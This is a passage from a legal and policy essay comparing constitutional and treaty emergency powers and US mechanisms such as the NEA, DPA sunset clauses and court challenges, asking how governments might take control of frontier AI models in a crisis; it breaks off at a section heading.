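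| Which rights are safe | None listed | Nearly all | Life, personal liberty and some criminal-law protections | Life, dignity and parts of several others |
| Can the lower house be dissolved? | No | No | Yes | Section 37 has no ban |

France's clause gives the most power to one person. The president may invoke it when the country's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments are under serious and immediate threat and the normal working of government has broken down. Only Charles de Gaulle has done so, on 23 April 1961, after four generals seized power in Algiers. Their revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September. France's highest administrative court ruled in 1962 that it couldn't review his decision. Under a rule added in 2008, the Constitutional Council must examine whether the conditions still hold after 60 days, or after 30 if enough legislators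 ask, but it can only publish an opinion.

West Germany added emergency clauses to its constitution in 1968, with the Weimar presidential decrees in mind. They apply only if German territory is under armed attack or imminent threat of one. If the lower house can't meet, a committee drawn from both chambers takes its place. The Constitutional Court keeps its powers, and parliament's term can't run out during the emergency. Most rights stay in force, but parliament may stop people from quitting certain jobs that defense depends on. Such a law could perhaps cover AI engineers.

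India's 44th Amendment, passed in 1978, blocked most of the methods Indira Gandhi had used in the emergency three years earlier. "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for declaring an emergency, so strikes and protests no longer qualify. The president needs the cabinet's decision in writing. A simple majority of the lower house can end an emergency, and a tenth of its members can force a special sitting to vote on it. Courts can always enforce the rights to life and personal liberty. The same amendment removed property from the list of fundamental rights, so an Indian company now has only a weaker guarantee that officials can't take its data center without some law authorizing it.

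South Africa has the strictest timetable. Section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996) requires a public debate and a majority of all members for the first extension, and 60 percent for every later one. A government with 55 percent of the seats would therefore need opposition votes within four months to keep an emergency going. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed rising majorities for the United States too. Any competent court in South Africa may strike down the declaration, an extension or anything done under them, and no emergency law may excuse officials for breaking the law.

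During the pandemic, however, the South African government relied on the Disaster Management Act of 2002 instead of section 37. Under the Act, a minister can declare a state of disaster for three months and extend it a month at a time without a vote. The Democratic Alliance, then in opposition, argued that this created an imitation state of emergency without the safeguards. In *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), the Constitutional Court of South Africa rejected the argument by six votes to three.

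Justice Leona Theron wrote for the majority that the law treats rights differently in a state of emergency than in a state of disaster. In a state of emergency, the government can justify a restriction that would normally be unconstitutional by showing that the emergency strictly requires it. In a state of disaster, it cannot use this justification, and courts struck down some of the pandemic rules. The three dissenting judges thought that parliament still needed the power to reject the minister's regulations.

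The majority's reasoning works best when an emergency measure restricts somebody's rights, because a court can then step in. It is less reassuring when the measure mainly gives a minister control over a technology. The Act's definition of a disaster includes a "human-caused occurrence" that threatens serious damage to infrastructure, so an AI-run attack on the power grid would probably qualify. A minister could then direct the response for months without a vote in parliament.

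The German and Indian clauses would not apply to a runaway AI model either, unless a foreign state or an armed group was behind it, because the model itself is not an armed attack or an armed rebellion. Narrow grounds like these stop governments from abusing the strongest powers, but they also encourage officials to look for a statute with fewer conditions.

The US Constitution has no procedure for declaring an emergency, no time limit on emergencies and no list of rights that the government may suspend during one. It does allow the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, "when in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it", and the Fifth Amendment has a small exception for military cases in wartime. Alexander Hamilton defended this kind of omission in 1787, arguing that nobody could foresee every danger to a nation, and so "no constitutional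 shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power to protect it. He meant the powers of the national government as a whole, which Congress shares, not those of the president alone.

The US Constitution's lack of a general emergency clause has some advantages. The rights to free speech and to compensation for seized property have no emergency exception, and the president can't dissolve Congress. But most of the limits on a president's emergency powers are in statutes, which Congress can loosen with an ordinary law. If the Constitution had a limit like South Africa's, which ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, loosening it would take a constitutional amendment.

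Some theorists doubt that rules written in advance can govern a real crisis. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* describes a long-running dispute between legalists, who want the law to regulate emergency powers, and extralegalists, who think a government facing a serious crisis must act outside the law. An official who acts outside the law at least can't claim to have acted legally. But if nobody has agreed on limits beforehand, opponents have a harder time showing that the official has crossed one.

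### How a state suspends its treaty duties

A government can follow its own constitution and still break a human rights treaty. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, has more than 170 member states. The United States is one of them, but the Senate declared when it approved the treaty that American courts couldn't enforce it directly. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain, France and Germany, and people in those countries can take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

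Both treaties allow derogation, the formal and temporary suspension of some of a state's duties. The rules in Article 4 of the ICCPR and Article 15 of the Convention are similar because Article 15 drew on an early draft of Article 4.

A state often doesn't need to derogate, because rights such as free expression and free movement already allow limits for public safety. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that judges first check whether a measure is lawful under the ordinary rules, and consider the derogation only if it isn't. Only ten European states derogated during the pandemic. Britain, France, Germany and Italy imposed lockdowns without doing so.

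A state that wants to derogate from its treaty obligations must first show a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The danger must be actual or imminent, and normal measures must be plainly inadequate. The emergency can be confined to one region. The European Court of Human Rights judges governments mainly on what they knew at the time. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires an official proclamation, so a government can't justify derogating from it by citing an emergency it never declared.

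Each measure must then be strictly necessary. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) applies this test to how long a measure lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The closest example it gives to an AI accident is a "major industrial accident". The Committee, a group of experts that monitors the ICCPR, thinks governments can generally handle such events with the ordinary limits on movement and assembly, so they would have no good reason to derogate from those rights.

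Some rights survive any emergency:

- Both treaties forbid derogation from the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment. Both also protect the right to life, though the European Convention makes an exception for deaths in lawful acts of war.
- The ICCPR adds freedom of thought and religion, recognition as a person before the law, and a ban on imprisoning people just because they can't fulfill a contract.
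- The Committee has read further protections into the ICCPR, including the basic elements of a fair trial and a ban on secret detention.

Privacy and freedom of expression are on neither treaty's list. South Africa's list leaves them out too.

Finally, the state has to tell the other members what it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. The ICCPR requires it to do this immediately. The newer French edition of the Court's guide, the *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme* (2025), reports that the Court accepted a delay of 12 days, while the body that used to screen its cases rejected delays of three and four months. States have often sent the United Nations only brief notices, and sometimes none.

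### How closely judges look

The European Court's first judgment on the merits of a case, *Lawless v. Ireland* in 1961, was about an emergency. Ireland had held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. The judges ruled for Ireland, accepting that a secret army's attacks threatened "the organised life of the community" and that the ordinary courts couldn't cope with them. They also noted the safeguards, which included a commission that could order a detainee's release.

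A group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, claiming that they were preventing a Communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, found that there had been no emergency to justify Greece's derogation from the Convention. Greece left the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, and the colonels stayed in power until 1974.

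After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it couldn't deport. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, although no other European country had derogated over the same threat. But it agreed with Britain's highest court that the detentions were disproportionate, because they applied only to foreigners when some British citizens posed the same danger.

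Judges usually defer to a government about whether an emergency exists and look more closely at how it responds. In 2021, though, the Court ruled that protests after an Armenian election had not threatened the life of the nation. It has also become stricter about the purpose of a measure. During the 2015 climate summit in Paris, French officials used the anti-terrorism emergency to put a man under house arrest because they feared violent protests. In 2024 the Court found that France had not shown any convincing link between him and terrorism. By the same reasoning, a government that derogated because of AI-run hacking couldn't use the derogation to detain people who protest outside data centers.

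The Court is less strict about time than the Human Rights Committee, which insists that derogations be temporary. The Court has never explicitly required this of an emergency, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland that lasted for decades. But it demands stronger reasons as a threat fades. With AI, officials could argue that the threat isn't fading, because each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

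### Testing the rules on an AI emergency

Suppose attackers use a frontier model to disable hospitals across a European country. The government orders the developer to shut the model down, then seizes its weights and uses the model to read the whole population's messages. If the attacks were continuing, the European Court of Human Rights would almost certainly accept that an emergency existed. It might also defer to a government that acted on a credible warning of an attack, but it would probably not treat a forecast that AI could become dangerous in ten years as showing an imminent threat.

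The shutdown order would raise few problems under either treaty. A protocol to the European Convention protects the property of companies as well as people, but it lets states act in the general interest to control how owners use it. The developer could complain that the order had no legal basis or was grossly unfair, but it would probably lose if the hospitals were still under attack. The ICCPR contains no right to property, and the Committee hears complaints only from individuals.

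Users of the model might have a better claim, because freedom of expression includes the right to receive information. In 2015 the Court ruled against Turkey for blocking all of YouTube, in a case brought by three law professors who used it for their work. A year earlier, it had rejected a complaint from a man who had lost access to two music websites, partly because he could get music elsewhere. People who lost one chatbot but could switch to another would be in a similar position. A ban on every capable model would affect users' rights more seriously, and an order to stop a training run would not affect users.

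Seizing the weights would raise a stronger property claim. The Court treats intellectual property as a possession and normally expects a state that takes possessions to pay an amount reasonably related to their value. If the government only copied the file, it could argue, as an American agency could, that the company had lost little. A state can also derogate from the right to property, and neither treaty forbids a government from owning the world's most powerful model. Even if the company won, the most likely remedy would be money.

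The government might also order the company's engineers to keep the seized model running. Both treaties ban forced labor but exclude work that the state demands in an emergency threatening the community's life or well-being. The engineers could still object if the order outlasted the danger, or if officials used the model for something unrelated to the attacks.

Mass surveillance of people's messages would interfere with their privacy under both treaties, and it can also discourage them from speaking freely or meeting. In a 2015 case against Russia, the Court allowed a man to challenge a system of secret surveillance without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. The Court doesn't ban bulk interception outright, but in 2021 it found Britain's system unlawful because the system lacked safeguards such as independent approval. A government could try to derogate from the right to privacy,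 but it would struggle to show that the attacks on the hospitals strictly required it to read everybody's messages, especially after the attacks had stopped.

These treaties therefore protect individuals better than they prevent control over technology from becoming concentrated. Suppose a government paid every AI company a fair price, gave one minister sole authority over all frontier models, and detained and spied on nobody. Control would be extremely concentrated, but it would be hard to identify anyone whose treaty rights had been violated. The ICCPR does give all "peoples" a right of self-determination, and citizens the right to vote and take part in public affairs. But the Human Rights Committee doesn't consider individual complaints about self-determination, and the minister's authority wouldn't by itself stop anyone from voting.

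Human rights lawyers could reply that these rights protect the distribution of power indirectly. With a free press, open courts and honest elections, voters can remove a government that holds on to control of AI. This is a good argument while those institutions still work, and Indian voters did remove Indira Gandhi in 1977. But people usually can't bring a treaty claim until the government has used its power against someone. By then, the government might already have a model that could help it identify opponents, and the European Court of Human Rights has often taken years to rule.

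## Do expiry dates and legislative votes end emergency powers?

A legislature can end an emergency power by voting to stop it (legislative termination) or by giving it an expiry date and not renewing it (a sunset clause). Neither works reliably in the United States. Since 1976, Congress has ended only one national emergency by a vote, and the president had already said he would end it a month later. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) at least 53 times rather than let it expire. But in December 2024, South Korea's parliament stopped martial law within hours of its declaration.

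### The vote that Congress lost

Congress distrusted presidents when it passed the NEA. Little, writing for History.com, links the Act to revelations about Watergate, the bombing of Cambodia and the FBI's covert operations against domestic groups. The Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president, so he couldn't veto it. It also required each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end each emergency.

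The Supreme Court undid the first of these checks in 1983, in a case about deportation. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa. The immigration authorities let him stay, but the House alone voted to overrule them, as immigration law then allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* the Court held by seven to two that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would invalidate similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes. These included the NEA's concurrent resolution and, probably, the clause in section 706 of the Communications Act that lets both chambers end the president's wartime control of networks early.

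In 1985 Congress amended the NEA so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. The table shows how the amendment changed the number of votes needed, assuming that every member votes, and compares the amended rule with a sunset clause.

| Rule | Votes needed to end the power | Votes that keep it alive |
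|---|---|---|
| NEA, 1976 | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate | 218 in the House or 50 in the Senate |
| NEA since 1985, after a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate |
| Sunset clause | 218 in the House or, usually, 41 in the Senate, to block renewal | 218 in the House and, usually, 60 in the Senate |

To keep emergency powers, a president once needed the support of half of one chamber, but now needs just over a third. Nearly every president has that many loyal members.

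### The border-wall votes

Trump declared his border-wall emergency on 15 February 2019. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans in favor. Under the 1976 rules the emergency would have ended that day, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two thirds needed.

In the autumn, both chambers passed a second resolution to end the emergency. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding the veto. By then the Pentagon had used the emergency to take $3.6 billion for the wall from military construction projects.

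The NEA does stop congressional leaders from letting a resolution die without a vote. Once a member introduces one, the committee has 15 calendar days to report it, and the chamber must vote within three more days. But the House can change its own rules. In March 2025 its Republican majority declared that the remaining days of the session wouldn't count as calendar days for resolutions against the new emergencies Trump had declared to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The next month the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canadian emergency, but the House didn't take up the resolution. When the House finally voted on a similar resolution in February 2026, it passed by 219 to 211, well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

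Another obstacle, besides *Chadha*, is that a president's party often won't vote against him. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end the energy emergency, which Trump has since used to support power projects for data centers. The resolution would have failed under the 1976 rules too.

A forced vote can still help end emergency powers if the president wants to avoid losing it. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, George W. Bush suspended a law that makes federal contractors pay construction workers the going local wage. George Miller, a Democratic congressman, used the NEA to demand a vote, and some Republicans also objected. Bush revoked the suspension on 3 November, before the House could vote.

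Congress has ended only one emergency, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. He had planned to let the emergency run until 11 May.

Congress ignored the six-month reviews for four decades. In 1987 a company harmed by the trade embargo on Nicaragua argued that the emergency behind the embargo had lapsed because Congress hadn't held the reviews. A federal appeals court disagreed. It read the Act as giving members a chance to vote, so an emergency continues if they don't vote.

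### Dozens of emergencies, some older than the officials who renew them

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total of 48 in its title. That fits the list in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which is current to 24 June 2026. The list shows more than 40 emergencies that Trump had renewed within the previous year, plus others less than a year old.

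The oldest emergency on the list dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency. At least a dozen emergencies are more than 20 years old, and roughly half of the list dates from 2015 or earlier.

Most of these are sanctions programs under IEEPA, and there is a reasonable case for keeping many of them. If a president let the Iran emergency lapse, he could lose the legal basis for measures that both parties support. But Congress could put those measures into ordinary law, as it did with export controls in 2018. As long as they depend on emergency declarations, the president's annual renewal notice is a formality, and he can base new orders on old declarations.

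Several of these emergencies already involve AI. One, declared in 2015 over cyberattacks, was renewed in March 2026 and is still in force. The Commerce Department cited it in 2024 when it proposed rules for cloud companies. Biden declared another in August 2023 over advances by countries such as China in sensitive technologies, including AI, so that he could restrict American investment in those countries.

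An emergency can also last longer than the measures it supported. Trump renewed his 2025 trade-deficit emergency in March 2026, a month after the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA didn't authorize the tariffs he had imposed under that emergency.

The one-year default ends emergencies mainly when presidents lose interest in them. No president seems to have renewed or formally ended the 2009 swine flu emergency or the 2020 emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because Trump renewed it late.

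### The Defense Production Act's many deadlines

A sunset clause avoids the *Chadha* problem because Congress doesn't have to pass anything to end the power. The DPA has had one since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals, about one every 17 months. Some were for five or six years and others for much less. The report also finds at least two lapses in the past 40 years.

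The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, while the United States was preparing for and fighting the Gulf War. George H. W. Bush got around it in January 1991 with an executive order that relied on other laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act, to give military orders priority. The second lapse began on 1 October 2025, when the government shut down, and ended in mid-November. It happened because Congress failed to agree on a budget, not because Congress had decided that the president should lose these powers.

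Counting the one that caused this lapse, the Act has had four expiry dates in less than 15 months:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let the Act lapse for about six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | Replaced the date in December 2025, through the annual defense bill |
| 30 September 2026 | Replaced the date in September 2026, through a stopgap spending law |
| 11 December 2026 | Had agreed on no replacement by 7 December |

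The latest extension of the DPA shows how little thought a renewal can involve. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the stopgap, replaces the old date with the new one in a single sentence, between a section on food aid and a section on fees for chemical regulation. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) lists the DPA among several laws the bill extended, along with highway programs and trade preferences for Africa. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Act six months earlier, but a member of Congress who wanted to limit such threats would have had to hold up funding for the whole government.

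Congress has left dealing with the next deadline until the last moment. At the end of November, Senator Mike Rounds said he expected another stopgap into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A week later, the two chambers still disagreed about whether to pass one large package or a simple funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). A draft House amendment dated 8 December would move the funding deadline to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*). Moving that deadline doesn't extend the DPA unless Congress also changes the expiry date in section 717 of the Act.

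Four parts of the Act never expire:

- limits on the president's power under the Act, including a ban on wage and price controls without Congress's approval;
- protection from liability for companies that follow orders under the Act;
- voluntary agreements between competitors;
- the government's review of foreign investment in American companies.

The power to review foreign investment used to expire with the rest of the Defense Production Act. It lapsed in 1990, and Congress made it permanent the following year. Sunset clauses often weaken this way, because a lapse that causes alarm gives supporters a reason to remove the expiry date.

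If the rest of the Act lapsed, the government could no longer issue new rated orders or allocations under it, or demand information from AI developers. A lapse would protect AI companies better than missile makers, because the Pentagon could still use section 18 to get munitions, as Bush did, but not to get access to a model. Rival developers could still use a voluntary agreement to pause together.

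### What happened to the PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It widened the government's surveillance powers, and some legislators agreed to it only because 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005.

When that deadline came, Congress briefly extended it twice and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the 16 permanent. It added some safeguards, such as a clearer right for recipients to challenge an order for records. Congress gave the other two a new expiry date. One allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. A third power, from a 2004 law, had the same expiry date and covered "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

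Congress renewed all three in 2010 and twice in 2011, with few changes. Most members didn't know that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, because the government and a secret court had interpreted the section in private. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. A federal oversight board then reported finding no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

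Congress seriously contested the next renewal, due by 1 June 2015, and the powers lapsed for about a day before it passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The agency abandoned the replacement program in 2019 after technical problems. In March 2020 the three powers expired again. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the effort. Congress hasn't restored the powers since, though the FBI may still use them in investigations that began before the deadline.

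Of the original 16 provisions, 14 became permanent and two lapsed more than 18 years after Congress passed them. That is a better record than the NEA's, but the 2015 review was serious only because of a leak.

### When a deadline forces a real decision

The 2015 deadline worked because the government had to accept limits to keep the other powers. By then, legislators also knew what officials had been doing, and a bipartisan coalition was willing to let the powers lapse. In 2011 the same sunset clause had changed almost nothing, because few members knew there was anything to object to.

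Renewal becomes routine when a lapse looks dangerous, the details are secret or dull, and leaders can attach the extension to a bill that has to pass. The DPA in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. Short extensions can give members time to negotiate changes, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the approaching deadline probably helped prompt the April bill to narrow the Act's priority power. But by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill, and each extension made it easier to put off a decision.

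Britain's experience in the pandemic was similar. Parliament had to vote every six months on whether to renew the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act. In September 2020 the House of Commons voted 330 to 24 to renew them after a 90-minute debate. Members could only accept or reject the powers as a group, not amend them, so even critics had reason to vote yes during a second wave of infections.

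A state of emergency can also expire on schedule after legislators have written similar powers into ordinary law. France let the state of emergency it declared in 2015 end on 1 November 2017, after six extensions. Two days earlier, a new counterterrorism law had put milder versions of the emergency house arrest and search powers into ordinary law. These also had an expiry date, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

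An expiry date on emergency control of AI would face the same pressures, perhaps stronger. Officials could say that a lapse would leave the country exposed to the next model, and much of the evidence would be classified. The framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government still hadn't published in October, would be hard for most legislators to assess. A deadline would do more good if the government had to publish how it used the power, and if renewal came up as a separate bill that legislators could amend.

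### Six hours in Seoul

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which controlled parliament, of paralyzing the government and siding with North Korea. A military decree banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under army control.

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The Assembly has one chamber and 300 seats, so 151 votes are enough, and the president has no veto. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted to end martial law and none voted against. Yoon announced around 4:30 a.m. that he would comply. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

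The rule mattered, but members had to reach the chamber to use it. Police closed the gates, reopened them to members for about half an hour, and closed them again. Woo Won-shik, the 67-year-old speaker, climbed a fence to get in. Crowds gathered outside. Parliamentary staff blocked doors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers at the special forces who had broken in through windows.

Some soldiers and officers didn't try very hard to stop the vote. An officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters by repeatedly refusing to clear them. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. He didn't do so, and Yoon denied giving the order. Politics also helped the vote pass, because the opposition held 192 seats and the leader of Yoon's own party immediately opposed martial law.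 Eighteen members of that party voted to end it.

The margin was small in practice. If the army had arrested 40 of the 190 members on their way in, the Assembly would have been one vote short. If the helicopters had come an hour earlier, the vote might not have happened. Soldiers cut the power to part of the building a few minutes after the vote. The rule would also have failed, without any soldiers, if Yoon's party had held a loyal majority. An American-style veto would have defeated it too, because Yoon could have rejected the resolution and used the time before a second vote to clear the chamber.

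The rule had already failed in South Korea in May 1980, when the Assembly was due to meet and consider ending an earlier period of martial law. General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country three days before the meeting, and troops kept the members out of the building. Chun became president that year and stayed in power until 1988.

The 2024 vote also depended on people knowing what was happening. Yoon announced martial law on television, and people watched on their phones as the soldiers arrived. A government that took control of an AI company might do it with a confidential letter, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, and legislators might learn of it days later. They would have less reason to rush to the chamber, and an agency could already have the model weights by the time they voted.

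## Can courts stop an unlawful emergency order in time?

A company can challenge an unlawful emergency order in court on the day it arrives, without waiting for Congress. American judges have blocked some orders within hours and taken years over others. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from running the steel mills and Trump from collecting emergency tariffs, but both orders stayed in force until it ruled. Even a ruling within hours could come too late to stop an agency from copying a model's weights, which takes less than an hour.

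### What judges decide and what they avoid

A court may have to decide whether an emergency exists, whether the statute allows the measure, whether the measure violates somebody's rights, and what to do if it is unlawful. American judges mostly avoid the first question, because the NEA gives them no definition of an emergency to apply and they doubt they know more about foreign threats than the president does. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff case, the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody could review Trump's declarations. The Court ruled against him on the ground that IEEPA did not allow tariffs, and did not decide whether long-standing trade deficits were an emergency.

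Judges are more willing to block an emergency order when the statute sets a factual condition. In 2025 Trump sent National Guard troops to Portland under a law that applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". A federal judge blocked the deployment, and Goitein notes that the protests there had involved no violence in the preceding weeks. An AI company could similarly dispute whether a threat came from abroad, as IEEPA requires. It would have less to dispute under the DPA's priority power, which depends only on what the president deems "necessary or appropriate".

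Judges also prefer to decide a case on the statute rather than on constitutional rights, because Congress can correct their reading by amending the statute. Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling for Anthropic relied on both the statute and the company's rights (Huamani 2026).

### The steel mills, 1952

The United Steelworkers called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it began, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

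The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government's lawyers claimed that the president had "inherent power" to prevent a catastrophe, and didn't rely on a statute. They called the DPA's seizure procedure, then still in force, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

On 2 June 1952, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected President Truman's claim that he could seize the steel mills, ruling six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it to Truman. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and voted against it.

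The majority was less united than the vote suggests. According to Fisher's encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and William Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority for a seizure. Courts have since relied more on the opinion of Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, than on Black's. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant, which Truman's lawyers now cited as a precedent. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

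- With authorization from Congress, express or implied, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" and has only his own constitutional powers to rely on.
- Against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

### Taking a model's weights

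Suppose attackers are using AI to disable hospitals, and the president orders the Army to copy a frontier AI company's model weights. If Congress had passed a law allowing this, the company would have little hope of stopping the order. Justice Jackson wrote that a seizure under an Act of Congress would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions." The company could still demand payment or argue that the law was unconstitutional.

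If no law mentioned model weights, the president would say that Congress had left the question open. A judge might then tolerate a seizure while the hospitals were under attack but become less patient afterward. The company would deny that Congress had been silent. Jackson put the steel seizure in his lowest category because Congress had already provided other procedures, such as a law that allowed the government to take a plant whose owner refused a compulsory order. That law is still in force, and Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953. The company's argument is good, though the government could answer that the Congress of 1953 had no view on model weights.

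If Congress had forbidden the seizure, or had required a procedure that the president skipped, he would almost certainly lose in court. His lawyers would argue that the commander in chief needed the model for operations abroad. Truman made a similar argument when he seized steel mills during the Korean War, and Justice Jackson rejected it. Jackson would give the president wide latitude to use the armed forces against the outside world, but not to seize property at home because the military needed it.

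A president would probably avoid this argument by claiming that some existing statute allowed the seizure. The outcome would then depend on how a court interpreted an old law.

### When the Supreme Court deferred

In 1942 the Army ordered people of Japanese descent to leave the West Coast, and Congress made it a crime to disobey. Fred Korematsu, an American-born welder, stayed in California, and a court convicted him. In December 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States*. It accepted the Army's claim that there had been no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Justice Jackson dissented, warning that the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up.

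On the same day, the Court ruled that the government had to free Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty it had conceded. The Court found that neither the statute nor the president's orders authorized detaining a loyal citizen. So the justices did not question the Army's account of the danger, but they read its legal authority narrowly. Endo had gone to court in July 1942, almost two and a half years earlier.

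The Army's account turned out to be unreliable. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence contradicting that account. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that *Korematsu* was wrong the day it was decided.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) is a more useful precedent for a government that wants control of AI. To free the American hostages in Iran, President Carter agreed to release frozen Iranian assets and move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that Iran owed money, sued. The Court found that IEEPA authorized the president to release the assets but not to suspend the claims. It upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements with other countries.

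If officials spend several years deciding when companies may release AI models and Congress never objects, a government lawyer could similarly argue that Congress has accepted the practice. The argument has limits, because the Supreme Court described its 1981 decision as narrow and refused to extend it to tariffs in 2026. But the argument still gives companies and legislators a reason to object early.

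### The emergency tariffs

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Small businesses and 12 states sued. The act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six to three that this does not authorize tariffs.

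The six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or duties, and that the government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. They also agreed that when Congress does let presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate or duration. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's almost 50 years.

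The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine, with its demand for clear words from Congress. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps:

- Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. Roberts borrowed a warning from Jackson's steel opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".
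- Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary reading was enough. Kagan counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the provision, such as "block" and "transfer", and found that none of the other 98 raised revenue.
- Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. Kavanaugh found it odd that a president could block every import from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He thought the text was clear enough to satisfy the doctrine, which in any case shouldn't apply to foreign affairs.

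Even the three justices who applied the doctrine didn't fully agree about it. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard against presidents who take power from Congress. Barrett sees it as part of reading a text in context, and thinks judges should not reject the most natural reading of a law just to protect Congress. The implications will probably take years to work out, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

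### What the ruling means for old laws and new AI

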